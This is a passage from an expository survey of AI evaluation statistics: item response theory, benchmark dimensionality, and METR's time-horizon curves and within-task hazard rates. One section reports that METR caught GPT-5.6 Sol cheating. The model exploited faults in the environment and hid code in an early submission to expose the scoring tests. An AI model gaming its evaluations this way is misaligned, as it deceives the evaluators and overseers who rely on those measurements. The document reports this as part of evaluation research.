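Questions that the model gets right about half the time are the most informative about its ability. In the simplest version of the formula, the information a question gives is proportional to P(1 - P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. That product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a question at the 50% rate gives about five times as much information as one at 95%.

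Truong and colleagues report that 50 questions per benchmark lead to decisions at least as accurate as those from traditional methods. They describe this as a 99.9% reduction in the number of questions, which would be correct if they used only 50 of all 37,682 questions. Using 50 from each of the ten benchmarks would be a 98.7% reduction. Either reduction first requires a one-time calibration, in which other models answer the questions so that the analyst can estimate how difficult each question is.

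Calibration can require fewer models when it uses the probabilities they assign to the correct options instead of right-or-wrong answers. Truong and colleagues fit these probabilities in simulations and found that two models were enough for a reliable calibration, 30 to 60 times fewer than with right-or-wrong answers. But the simulated answers came from the item response formula itself, with very little noise added, so the result shows how efficient the method is when its assumptions hold. Calibration with real models may require more than two.

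The same formula can describe repeated attempts. If a model solves a question with probability P on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 - (1 - P)^k. Truong and colleagues estimate P from ability and difficulty, then average the probability of success in k attempts over the questions. They tested this on 12 models and 120 questions, and they call the evidence preliminary.

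Ability scores are expected to transfer only between benchmarks that measure the same thing. An evaluator has to establish that two benchmarks do so before using a model's score on one to predict its score on the other.

### Separating ability from scale

When models vary widely in size, the first component may mostly reflect size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this happens both in observational scaling laws and in the factor models that social scientists use. Factor models infer hidden abilities from the scores but ignore model size, so their main factor tends to become a proxy for it.

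Kearns also criticises principal component analysis because it is designed to account for all the variation in scores, including variation caused by mislabelled answers, leaked test questions and chance. The resulting components may describe the original benchmarks well but predict results on new ones poorly.

The thesis proposes a structured capabilities model to address both problems. In it, model size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and each benchmark has its own error term. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. It fitted better than the factor model after accounting for complexity, and it did not need a dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This last comparison matters more, since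 adding abilities can always improve the fit to known results.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system that rates every question on 18 scales, which cover demands such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. The researchers applied it to 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. They then gave each model a profile that shows how its success changes as each demand increases.

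A language model rates the questions using written rubrics, so their difficulty doesn't depend on the results it is meant to explain. ADeLe resembles Reynolds's calculation of the shifts between his pipes in this respect, and differs from methods that infer difficulty from models' failures. It predicted success on individual questions better than systems based only on the questions' text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. The scales therefore contain useful information about difficulty, but several demands may usually rise together, so this result doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities.

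An average can also hide strengths that matter to someone who can use several models. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Average rank, win rate and Elo (a rating borrowed from chess) put the models in nearly the same order. A measure of each model's unique contribution to the best results on individual datasets agreed much less with that order. When several models are available, one that usually finishes fifth but is by far the best on one dataset may be more useful than one that always finishes second.

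### Do larger models differ along fewer dimensions?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues that benchmark scores become more one-dimensional as language models grow. If so, a single ability score would describe the largest models best. The preprint uses 63 models and five benchmarks, including HellaSwag for everyday reasoning and TruthfulQA for resistance to common falsehoods.

Amin calculates an effective number of dimensions,

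d = (λ1 + λ2 + ... + λ5)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ... + λ5²),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 5 if it is equal in five directions. The last column of the table gives the value expected for the same number of models if all five scores were independent, normally distributed and equally variable.

| Group | Models | Amin's d | Expected d for independent scores |
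|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness falls as reasoning improves | 26 | 1.38 | about 4.1 |
| Truthfulness rises as reasoning improves | 27 | 1.22 | about 4.1 |
| Frontier | 3 | 1.15 | about 1.5 |

Three points always lie in a plane, so the frontier group could not have a d above 2 even with thousands of benchmarks. Its low value is therefore weak evidence that the largest models have become more alike. Amin estimates uncertainty by resampling models within each family, but this doesn't work for three families that contribute one model each.

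The other two groups are large enough to compare, but Amin assigned models to them by whether truthfulness rises or falls as reasoning improves between neighbouring sizes in a family, not by size itself. That relationship changed at about 0.12 billion parameters in one family and 7 billion in another. Reasoning and truthfulness are also two of the five scores that determine d, so the groups aren't independent of the result.

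The measure also gives more weight to benchmarks with a wide spread of scores. If two benchmarks are unrelated, but scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one and 3 on the other, d is only 1.08. A low d can therefore hide an independent ability if scores on the benchmark that measures it vary little.

Other values of d for frontier models are higher. An appendix to the preprint gives 1.75. The companion preprint, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026), reports variances of 2.46, 0.42 and 0.11 for nine models on three benchmarks, which give a d of about 1.43. These values can't establish a trend because the sets of models and benchmarks differ.

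The companion preprint has better evidence about current models, from 34 models built by ten companies. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science) correlate at 0.72, so a straight-line prediction from coding scores accounts for about half the variation in science scores, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The five models with the highest coding scores are within 1.3 points of each other on coding but differ by up to 9.1 points on science.

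Amin also tested predictions for companies left out of the fit. Across four companies, the average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Predicting the average science score for every model would give an error of about 9.4 points, estimated from the reported correlation and typical error and assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. The comparison is rough because the four companies don't represent all 34 models equally. Even so, the strong correlation across the whole group seems to have helped little in predicting the scores of a new company's models.

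### Why scores can rise together

Benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even if models have no single underlying ability. Suppose models have five separate abilities, each tested by one benchmark. Each score is the sum of a part that rises with training compute and a part that depends on the model's specialisation in that ability, and the specialisations are independent. If the standard deviation of the compute part is three times that of each specialisation part, every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, and the first principal component accounts for 92% of the variation.

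If the models had more similar amounts of compute, so that the two parts varied equally, the correlation would fall to 0.5, the first component would account for only 60% of the variation, and Amin's d would rise from 1.2 to 2.5, even though the abilities would work the same way. Shares of variation like the 80% in observational scaling laws therefore depend on which models are included, and could be much lower for models with a narrower range of sizes.

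Developers' choices could also be a common cause, alongside compute. Developers copy one another's methods, train on similar text and try to improve on all the well-known benchmarks. Newer models can be better at both coding and science because their developers worked on both.

To test whether one ability is responsible for several scores, researchers have to change something about a model and see whether the scores still move together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared training texts and found that educational text improved results on MMLU but slightly worsened them on HellaSwag. A single ability that raises both scores could not produce that result.

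Amin gives another example, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered with the same parameters at two levels of computing effort. With more effort, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to the score that its coding result would predict. This is a single comparison, so part of the difference may be noise, but it suggests that extra effort helps some tasks more than others.

A single ability score is therefore safest for comparing models developed in similar ways and tested with similar effort. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low index value despite being very capable in its field. A company that wants a model for one kind of work would learn more from benchmarks of that work.

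## Does an agent's success depend only on task length relative to its horizon?

An ability score has no natural unit, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed using human time. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks and uses those times to express each agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's success rate is 50%. If success depended only on a task's length divided by the agent's horizon, this one number would be enough to predict the agent's success rate at any length.

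### How METR measures a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from a second to about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The agent's own working time isn't counted. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

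METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, in a form equivalent to

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where S is the success rate, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logit of S is b(ln h - ln t), so this is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

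### Agents share a curve only if they share a slope

Dividing t by h puts every agent's midpoint at 1, regardless of the data. The curves coincide elsewhere only if the agents have the same b.

An agent's success rate doesn't depend only on t/h, the ratio of task length to the agent's horizon, because the slope also differs between agents. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton ran METR's code on METR's original tasks and found fitted slopes ranging from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5 among the AI models, and a slope of 0.56 for the human testers. On a task one-tenth as long as its horizon, an agent with a slope of 0.71 succeeds 84% of the time, while one with a slope of 1.13 succeeds 93% of the time.

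Hilton's slopes are all slightly too low because METR's code included a penalty term that made every curve shallower than the data warranted. METR removed the term in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Much of the variation in slope may also be noise. METR tested this by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curves, and predicting each agent's results on the missing family. A single slope for all agents gave better predictions than a separate slope for each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) repeated the comparison with 26 models and 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope predicted better on all but one of the measures.

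The best evidence for t/h as a governing parameter is that the shared-slope curve, which needs only one number per agent, did better on tasks that weren't used in the fit. This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. With so few tasks, each agent's slope is hard to estimate, so a common value can predict better even if the true slopes differ somewhat.

For the strongest models, using a model's own slope instead of a shared one has a large effect on the estimated horizons. With its own slope, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. With the shared slope, which is about 0.84 based on METR's figures, the two horizons are about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes.

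Opus 4.6's individually fitted slope is so shallow partly because the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives a model this strong almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, where the suite has little data to correct it. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. An agent that performs strictly better should not get a shorter horizon, so the logistic curve must have the wrong shape somewhere.

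### Other curves

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve with no slope parameter to fit. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate on a task that takes a human time t is then S(t) = 2^(-t/h), the law of radioactive decay with the time horizon h as the half-life. This is the independent-step formula with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks completes 49% of two-hour tasks.

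Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He also fitted exponential curves to the published plots for six agents and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's curves, with one free parameter per agent instead of two, though he didn't run a formal statistical comparison.

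Hilton derived a different one-number curve by treating a task's length as its difficulty rating. In a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests such as chess, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their ratings. Hilton imagines drawing h random numbers for the agent and t for the task, with the agent succeeding if the largest number is one of its own. All h + t numbers are equally likely to be the largest, so the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with b = 1.

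The draws reflect the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, which decides the result. Hilton notes that errors in the recorded times would flatten the fitted curves, which could explain why most of the slopes are a little below 1. He also acknowledges that agents sometimes fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that it would be more natural to assume that an agent faces all the subtasks in turn, each with its own chance of failure.

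Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(-(t/h)^κ), which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. With κ = 1 this is Ord's curve, and with κ below 1 the success rate falls more slowly at long task lengths. Hamilton's estimates of κ were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans.

| Curve | Success rate at length t | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Value for the fitted AI models |
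|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic (METR) | 1/(1 + (t/h)^b) | 4^(-1/b) | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Constant hazard (Ord) | 2^(-t/h) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weibull (Hamilton) | 2^(-(t/h)^κ) | 0.32^(1/κ) | 0.15 to 0.28 |

The ranges for the log-logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same, so an evaluator can't tell from the ratio which curve is right. Hamilton couldn't tell from the full fits either. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and the logistic for seven, and a joint analysis of all the models slightly favoured the logistic. The two also did about equally well in METR's test on missing task families.

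The constant hazard is easier to reject. On Ord's reading of METR's plot, human testers completed about 50% of tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is correct for six hours.) A log-logistic curve with Hilton's human slope of 0.56 gives 24%, and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 gives 22%.

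Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the one-number curves well either. Given its 50% horizon of 12 hours, Hilton's curve predicts an 80% horizon of three hours and Ord's predicts nearly four, but the fitted value is 1 hour 10 minutes. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from 0.10 to 0.17, still well below the 0.25 that Hilton's curve predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. However, a curve averaged over many tasks may not show how failures arise within a single task.

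The choice of curve hardly matters for some purposes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to results on mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons.

### Tasks that an agent must almost never fail

The curves differ most at very high success rates, which matter to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The table gives the longest task that an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could complete at each success rate. The Weibull and log-logistic curves are equally steep at their midpoints.

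| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, b = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 4 seconds |

For tasks between 2.5 and 40 hours long, the log-logistic and Weibull curves differ by at most five percentage points, but their horizons at 99% success differ by a factor of 3.6. With a shallower slope of 0.6, close to the one fitted to Opus 4.6, that factor is more than eight. Hamilton reports that as the required success rate rises, the Weibull horizon becomes ten times and then a hundred times shorter than the logistic one. The post gives 99.9% as the success rate for both figures, so the tenfold figure is probably for a lower rate.

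One curve METR tried multiplies the logistic success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. It predicted results on the missing task families about as well as the ordinary logistic. But it never rises above 99.5%, so it implies that no task is short enough for an agent to complete 99.9% of the time.

Settling the question with more data of the same kind would be difficult. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, of which far fewer than 1% could be allowed to be faulty. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore doesn't publish 99% horizons.

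### The same ratio at different lengths

If success depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should succeed at three-minute tasks as often as an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds at 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested the underlying assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

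They kept the shared slope but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible increasing function f, the same for every agent. The logit of the success rate is then proportional to f(h) - f(t), which depends on t/h alone only if f is linear in the logarithm of time. The fitted f was close to linear over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes.

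Under the straight-line assumption with a slope of 0.84, both agents in the example should succeed 87% of the time. If f were flat from 3 to 30 minutes, the agent with the 30-minute horizon would succeed at only half of the three-minute tasks, because they would be as hard as the 30-minute ones. The real curve isn't quite flat, so that agent's true success rate is between 50% and 87%.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty and allows for similarities within task families. On task families left out of the fit, both of their statistical models scored better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, all three curves were nearly the same.

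The flat stretch also means that, on METR's plot of horizons against release dates, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement in the model than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both cover the same vertical distance. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the axis to match, the result was almost identical to METR's plot. They suggest that because METR's straight-line fit draws on every task a model attempts, it may measure ability well even where it converts that ability into the wrong number of minutes.

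### Tasks of the same length

A horizon of two hours could mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the rest. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, was in between. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

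Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if only task length and the agent's horizon determined the chance of success, an agent's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time across the suite. The actual figure was 83%. So t/h can describe an agent's average success over many tasks but still be a poor predictor of its success on any one of them.

This variation among tasks also affects the slope. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks of every recorded length are as hard as typical tasks five times longer, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks five times shorter. If the agent's slope is 2 on tasks of known difficulty, its 80% horizon on those tasks is half its 50% horizon. On the mixture, its 50% horizon is unchanged, but its 80% horizon is about a sixth of the 50% horizon. The fitted slope therefore depends partly on the task suite, and the same agent could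 have a steeper curve on a more uniform set of tasks.

Some kinds of tasks are harder for agents than others of the same length. METR found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks, which, like ordinary work, are less cleanly specified. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to support many conclusions about real jobs, and points to differences that METR itself lists: software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or limit resources.

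Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. That work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of messiness. Still, it is a reason not to use a horizon from one kind of task to plan another.

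### Other kinds of work

An agent's horizon also depends on the domain. In its January 2026 account of the method's limitations, METR reported that horizons for mathematics were roughly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Poor perception is one reason. A model with a two-hour horizon on software might have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks.

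A difference like this needn't rule out a common curve. If success still falls with length in the same way, an evaluator can estimate a separate horizon for each domain and divide task length by it. This requires an extra estimate for every agent in every domain, unless the ratio between domains is the same for all agents. METR has found similar exponential growth in horizons in several domains, which suggests the ratios may be fairly stable, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

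In other cases, human time predicts success poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR considers price a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, and has no explanation for the result. METR also found little relation between human time and success on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of jobs. A logistic curve fitted to such data would be nearly flat, so a small change in the results could move its midpoint from minutes to days.

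### Human times that nobody measured

Task length is much less certain than the diameter of a pipe, which Reynolds could measure far more precisely than he needed to. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and relies on an expert's estimate. The gaps are worst among the long tasks needed to test the strongest models. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

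METR compared repeated human attempts at the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where both existed. It concluded that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, because an error that lengthens a task's recorded time also makes the task more likely to rank among the longest.

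To estimate how noise in the task times affects the horizons, METR added more noise, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Errors in recorded task times don't always change t/h. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon doubles too, so t/h and the predicted success rates stay the same. But the errors don't cancel if they are proportionally larger for longer tasks. For example, if recorded time is proportional to true time raised to the power 1.2, the fitted slope is too low by a factor of 1.2. Each real doubling of a horizon then appears as a 2.3-fold increase, which makes progress look faster than it is.

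ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR doesn't do, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

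### Changing the mix of tasks

A model's horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured some of the same models.

| Model | Horizon with the old suite | Horizon with the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | -57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
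| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. The two suites can't be measuring the same property on different scales, because a change of unit would have left this ratio the same. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software that runs the tests. Both of GPT-4's horizons fall within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length, so a small difference in success rates there can produce a large difference in the horizon.

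A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Most of METR's task suite is private, but METR has published some tasks and solutions. Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark that rewards gradually improving a program. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of work. If so, the model has a longer horizon on optimisation than on other software tasks, and its overall horizon depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

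METR repeatedly resamples the tasks at random so that its confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks. With the new suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The intervals are too wide to show whether one model is 20% ahead of another, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

### Scoring the same runs in three ways

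Even with a fixed agent and fixed tasks, a horizon can depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests that METR would later use to score it.

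| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these horizons a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. With the shared slope of 0.84, the model's predicted success rate on a ten-hour task is 53% using the first horizon and at least 94% using the last.

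The best way to score cheating depends on the question being asked. A customer who needs honest work should count it as failure. But a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Discarding the attempts avoids treating them as either successes or failures, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for this model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

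Both of the longer horizons are also far longer than any task in the suite. The Decoder noted that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In May 2026, when METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical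 arguments.

Longer tasks provide data where the fit was previously extrapolated, but the old curve may not continue there. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might flatten again beyond a day of human work, or rise more steeply. The t/h ratio that corresponded to 80% success on short tasks could then correspond to a different success rate on tasks that take a week.

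## Can an average curve show how failures arise?

Averaging over tasks that differ in difficulty can produce a smooth curve that no single task follows. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 1 per hour. After t hours, the agent is still on track in a fraction e^(-0.1t) of the easy tasks and e^(-t) of the hard ones.

| Hours of work | Easy tasks still on track | Hard tasks still on track | Hard tasks as a share of those remaining | Average hazard per hour |
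|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 14% | 0.23 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.7% | 1% | 0.11 |

Each task's hazard stays constant, but the average hazard falls by a factor of five because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early. An analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works on a task.

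The average is still useful for some predictions. If nobody knows which kind of task an agent is working on, a run that has gone well for five hours is probably safer than a new one. But the average misleads anyone who wants to lengthen a particular task. On average, 75% of the runs that get through the first hour also get through the second, but on the hard tasks only 37% do.

### Ord's declining hazard

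In February 2026, Ord gave up his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He relied on Hamilton's Weibull fits, in which a shape parameter κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. For most AI models κ is about 0.6, so the hazard falls by about 24% each time the elapsed task time doubles. For humans κ is 0.37, and the hazard falls by 35%.

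Ord recognised that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But the models attempted many of the same tasks, so differences in difficulty among those tasks could have lowered κ for all of them. That would also help explain his observation that κ hardly changed as models improved.

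Ord warned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that differences in risk among tasks can make constant hazards look like a declining one. He suggested a similar explanation for the human curve, which mixes people of different ability. He doesn't return to either point in his 2026 post.

### One curve, three possible hazards

*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint that Ruiqi Zhao released in November 2026, shows how little a horizon curve reveals about the hazard within a task. The simplest case is METR's curve with a slope of 1, where the success rate is h/(h + t) for an agent with horizon h and a task of length t. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards vary among tasks with density h·e^(-hλ). The average success rate at length t is then

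∫ h·e^(-hλ)·e^(-λt) dλ = h/(h + t),

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is exactly METR's curve, although every task follows the half-life law that Ord first proposed, each with its own half-life. Zhao uses classical results to show that the same is possible for any slope up to 1.

Zhao also considers hazards that change during a task. In this more general model, an agent succeeds at a task with probability

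p = exp(-Z(t/s)^k),

where Z is a difficulty factor that varies among tasks, s sets the time scale, and k describes the hazard within each task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, can come from this model whenever k is at least as large as the curve's slope. Differences among tasks flatten the average curve and never steepen it, so the slope gives only a lower limit on k.

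A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with k = 0.8, k = 1 or k = 2. The three curves are identical at every length, so testing more tasks once each wouldn't tell them apart. Only a slope above 1 would narrow the possibilities, because within the model it requires a rising hazard.

The slope is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the slopes are between about 0.77 and 1. Weibull fits have the same limitation, because a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but varying difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, a stronger apparent decline in hazard than the one that convinced Ord.

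### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same tasks supply some of the missing information. If a task has a constant hazard, completing it twice carries the same risk of failure as completing one task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the hazard rises during a task, two runs carry the same risk as a single task less than twice as long, because failure is more likely in the longer task's extra minutes.

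In Zhao's model, two independent runs both succeed with probability

p² = exp(-2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(-Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k).

This is the probability that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. On an axis where each unit is a doubling of task length, the curve for both runs succeeding is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k units towards shorter tasks. The table gives results for a slope of 0.8 and a task as long as the 50% horizon.

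| k | Hazard within a task | Length of a single task with the same risk as two runs | Chance that both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times as long | 36% |
| 2 | Rising | 1.4 times as long | 43% |

The percentages are close together, so an evaluator needs many tasks to tell the cases apart.

Zhao also shows that testing whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require assuming that it follows a power of t. If the average hazard over a task never rises with the task's length, the shift is at least one doubling everywhere. An estimated shift clearly below one doubling is therefore evidence against both constant and falling hazards.

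### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's results, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one isn't an independent replication. Zhao counted a model as frontier if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes, which gives five frontier models in the older release and ten in the newer.

Runs launched together may fail together, for example because of a server fault. Both runs in a pair would then succeed together more often than if they were independent, which would make the estimate of 1/k too low. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, treating a gap of an hour between start times as the start of a new batch. The table shows how many frontier models had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely below one.

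| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed with humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5, the cross-batch estimate of 1/k was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54) in the older release and 0.45 (interval 0.23 to 0.82) in the newer one. In the main analyses, no model in either release had an interval entirely above one. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though they don't rule it out for every model.

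Zhao cites another analysis of the same data, by Merlet Echavarría, that supports the same conclusion. It found that the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

These results reflect how often repeated runs agree. GPT-5, for instance, either succeeded on every run or failed on every run for about two-thirds of the tasks in one range of lengths. If each task had a constant hazard, and hazards varied enough among tasks to produce this much agreement, the average curve should be flatter than the one METR measured.

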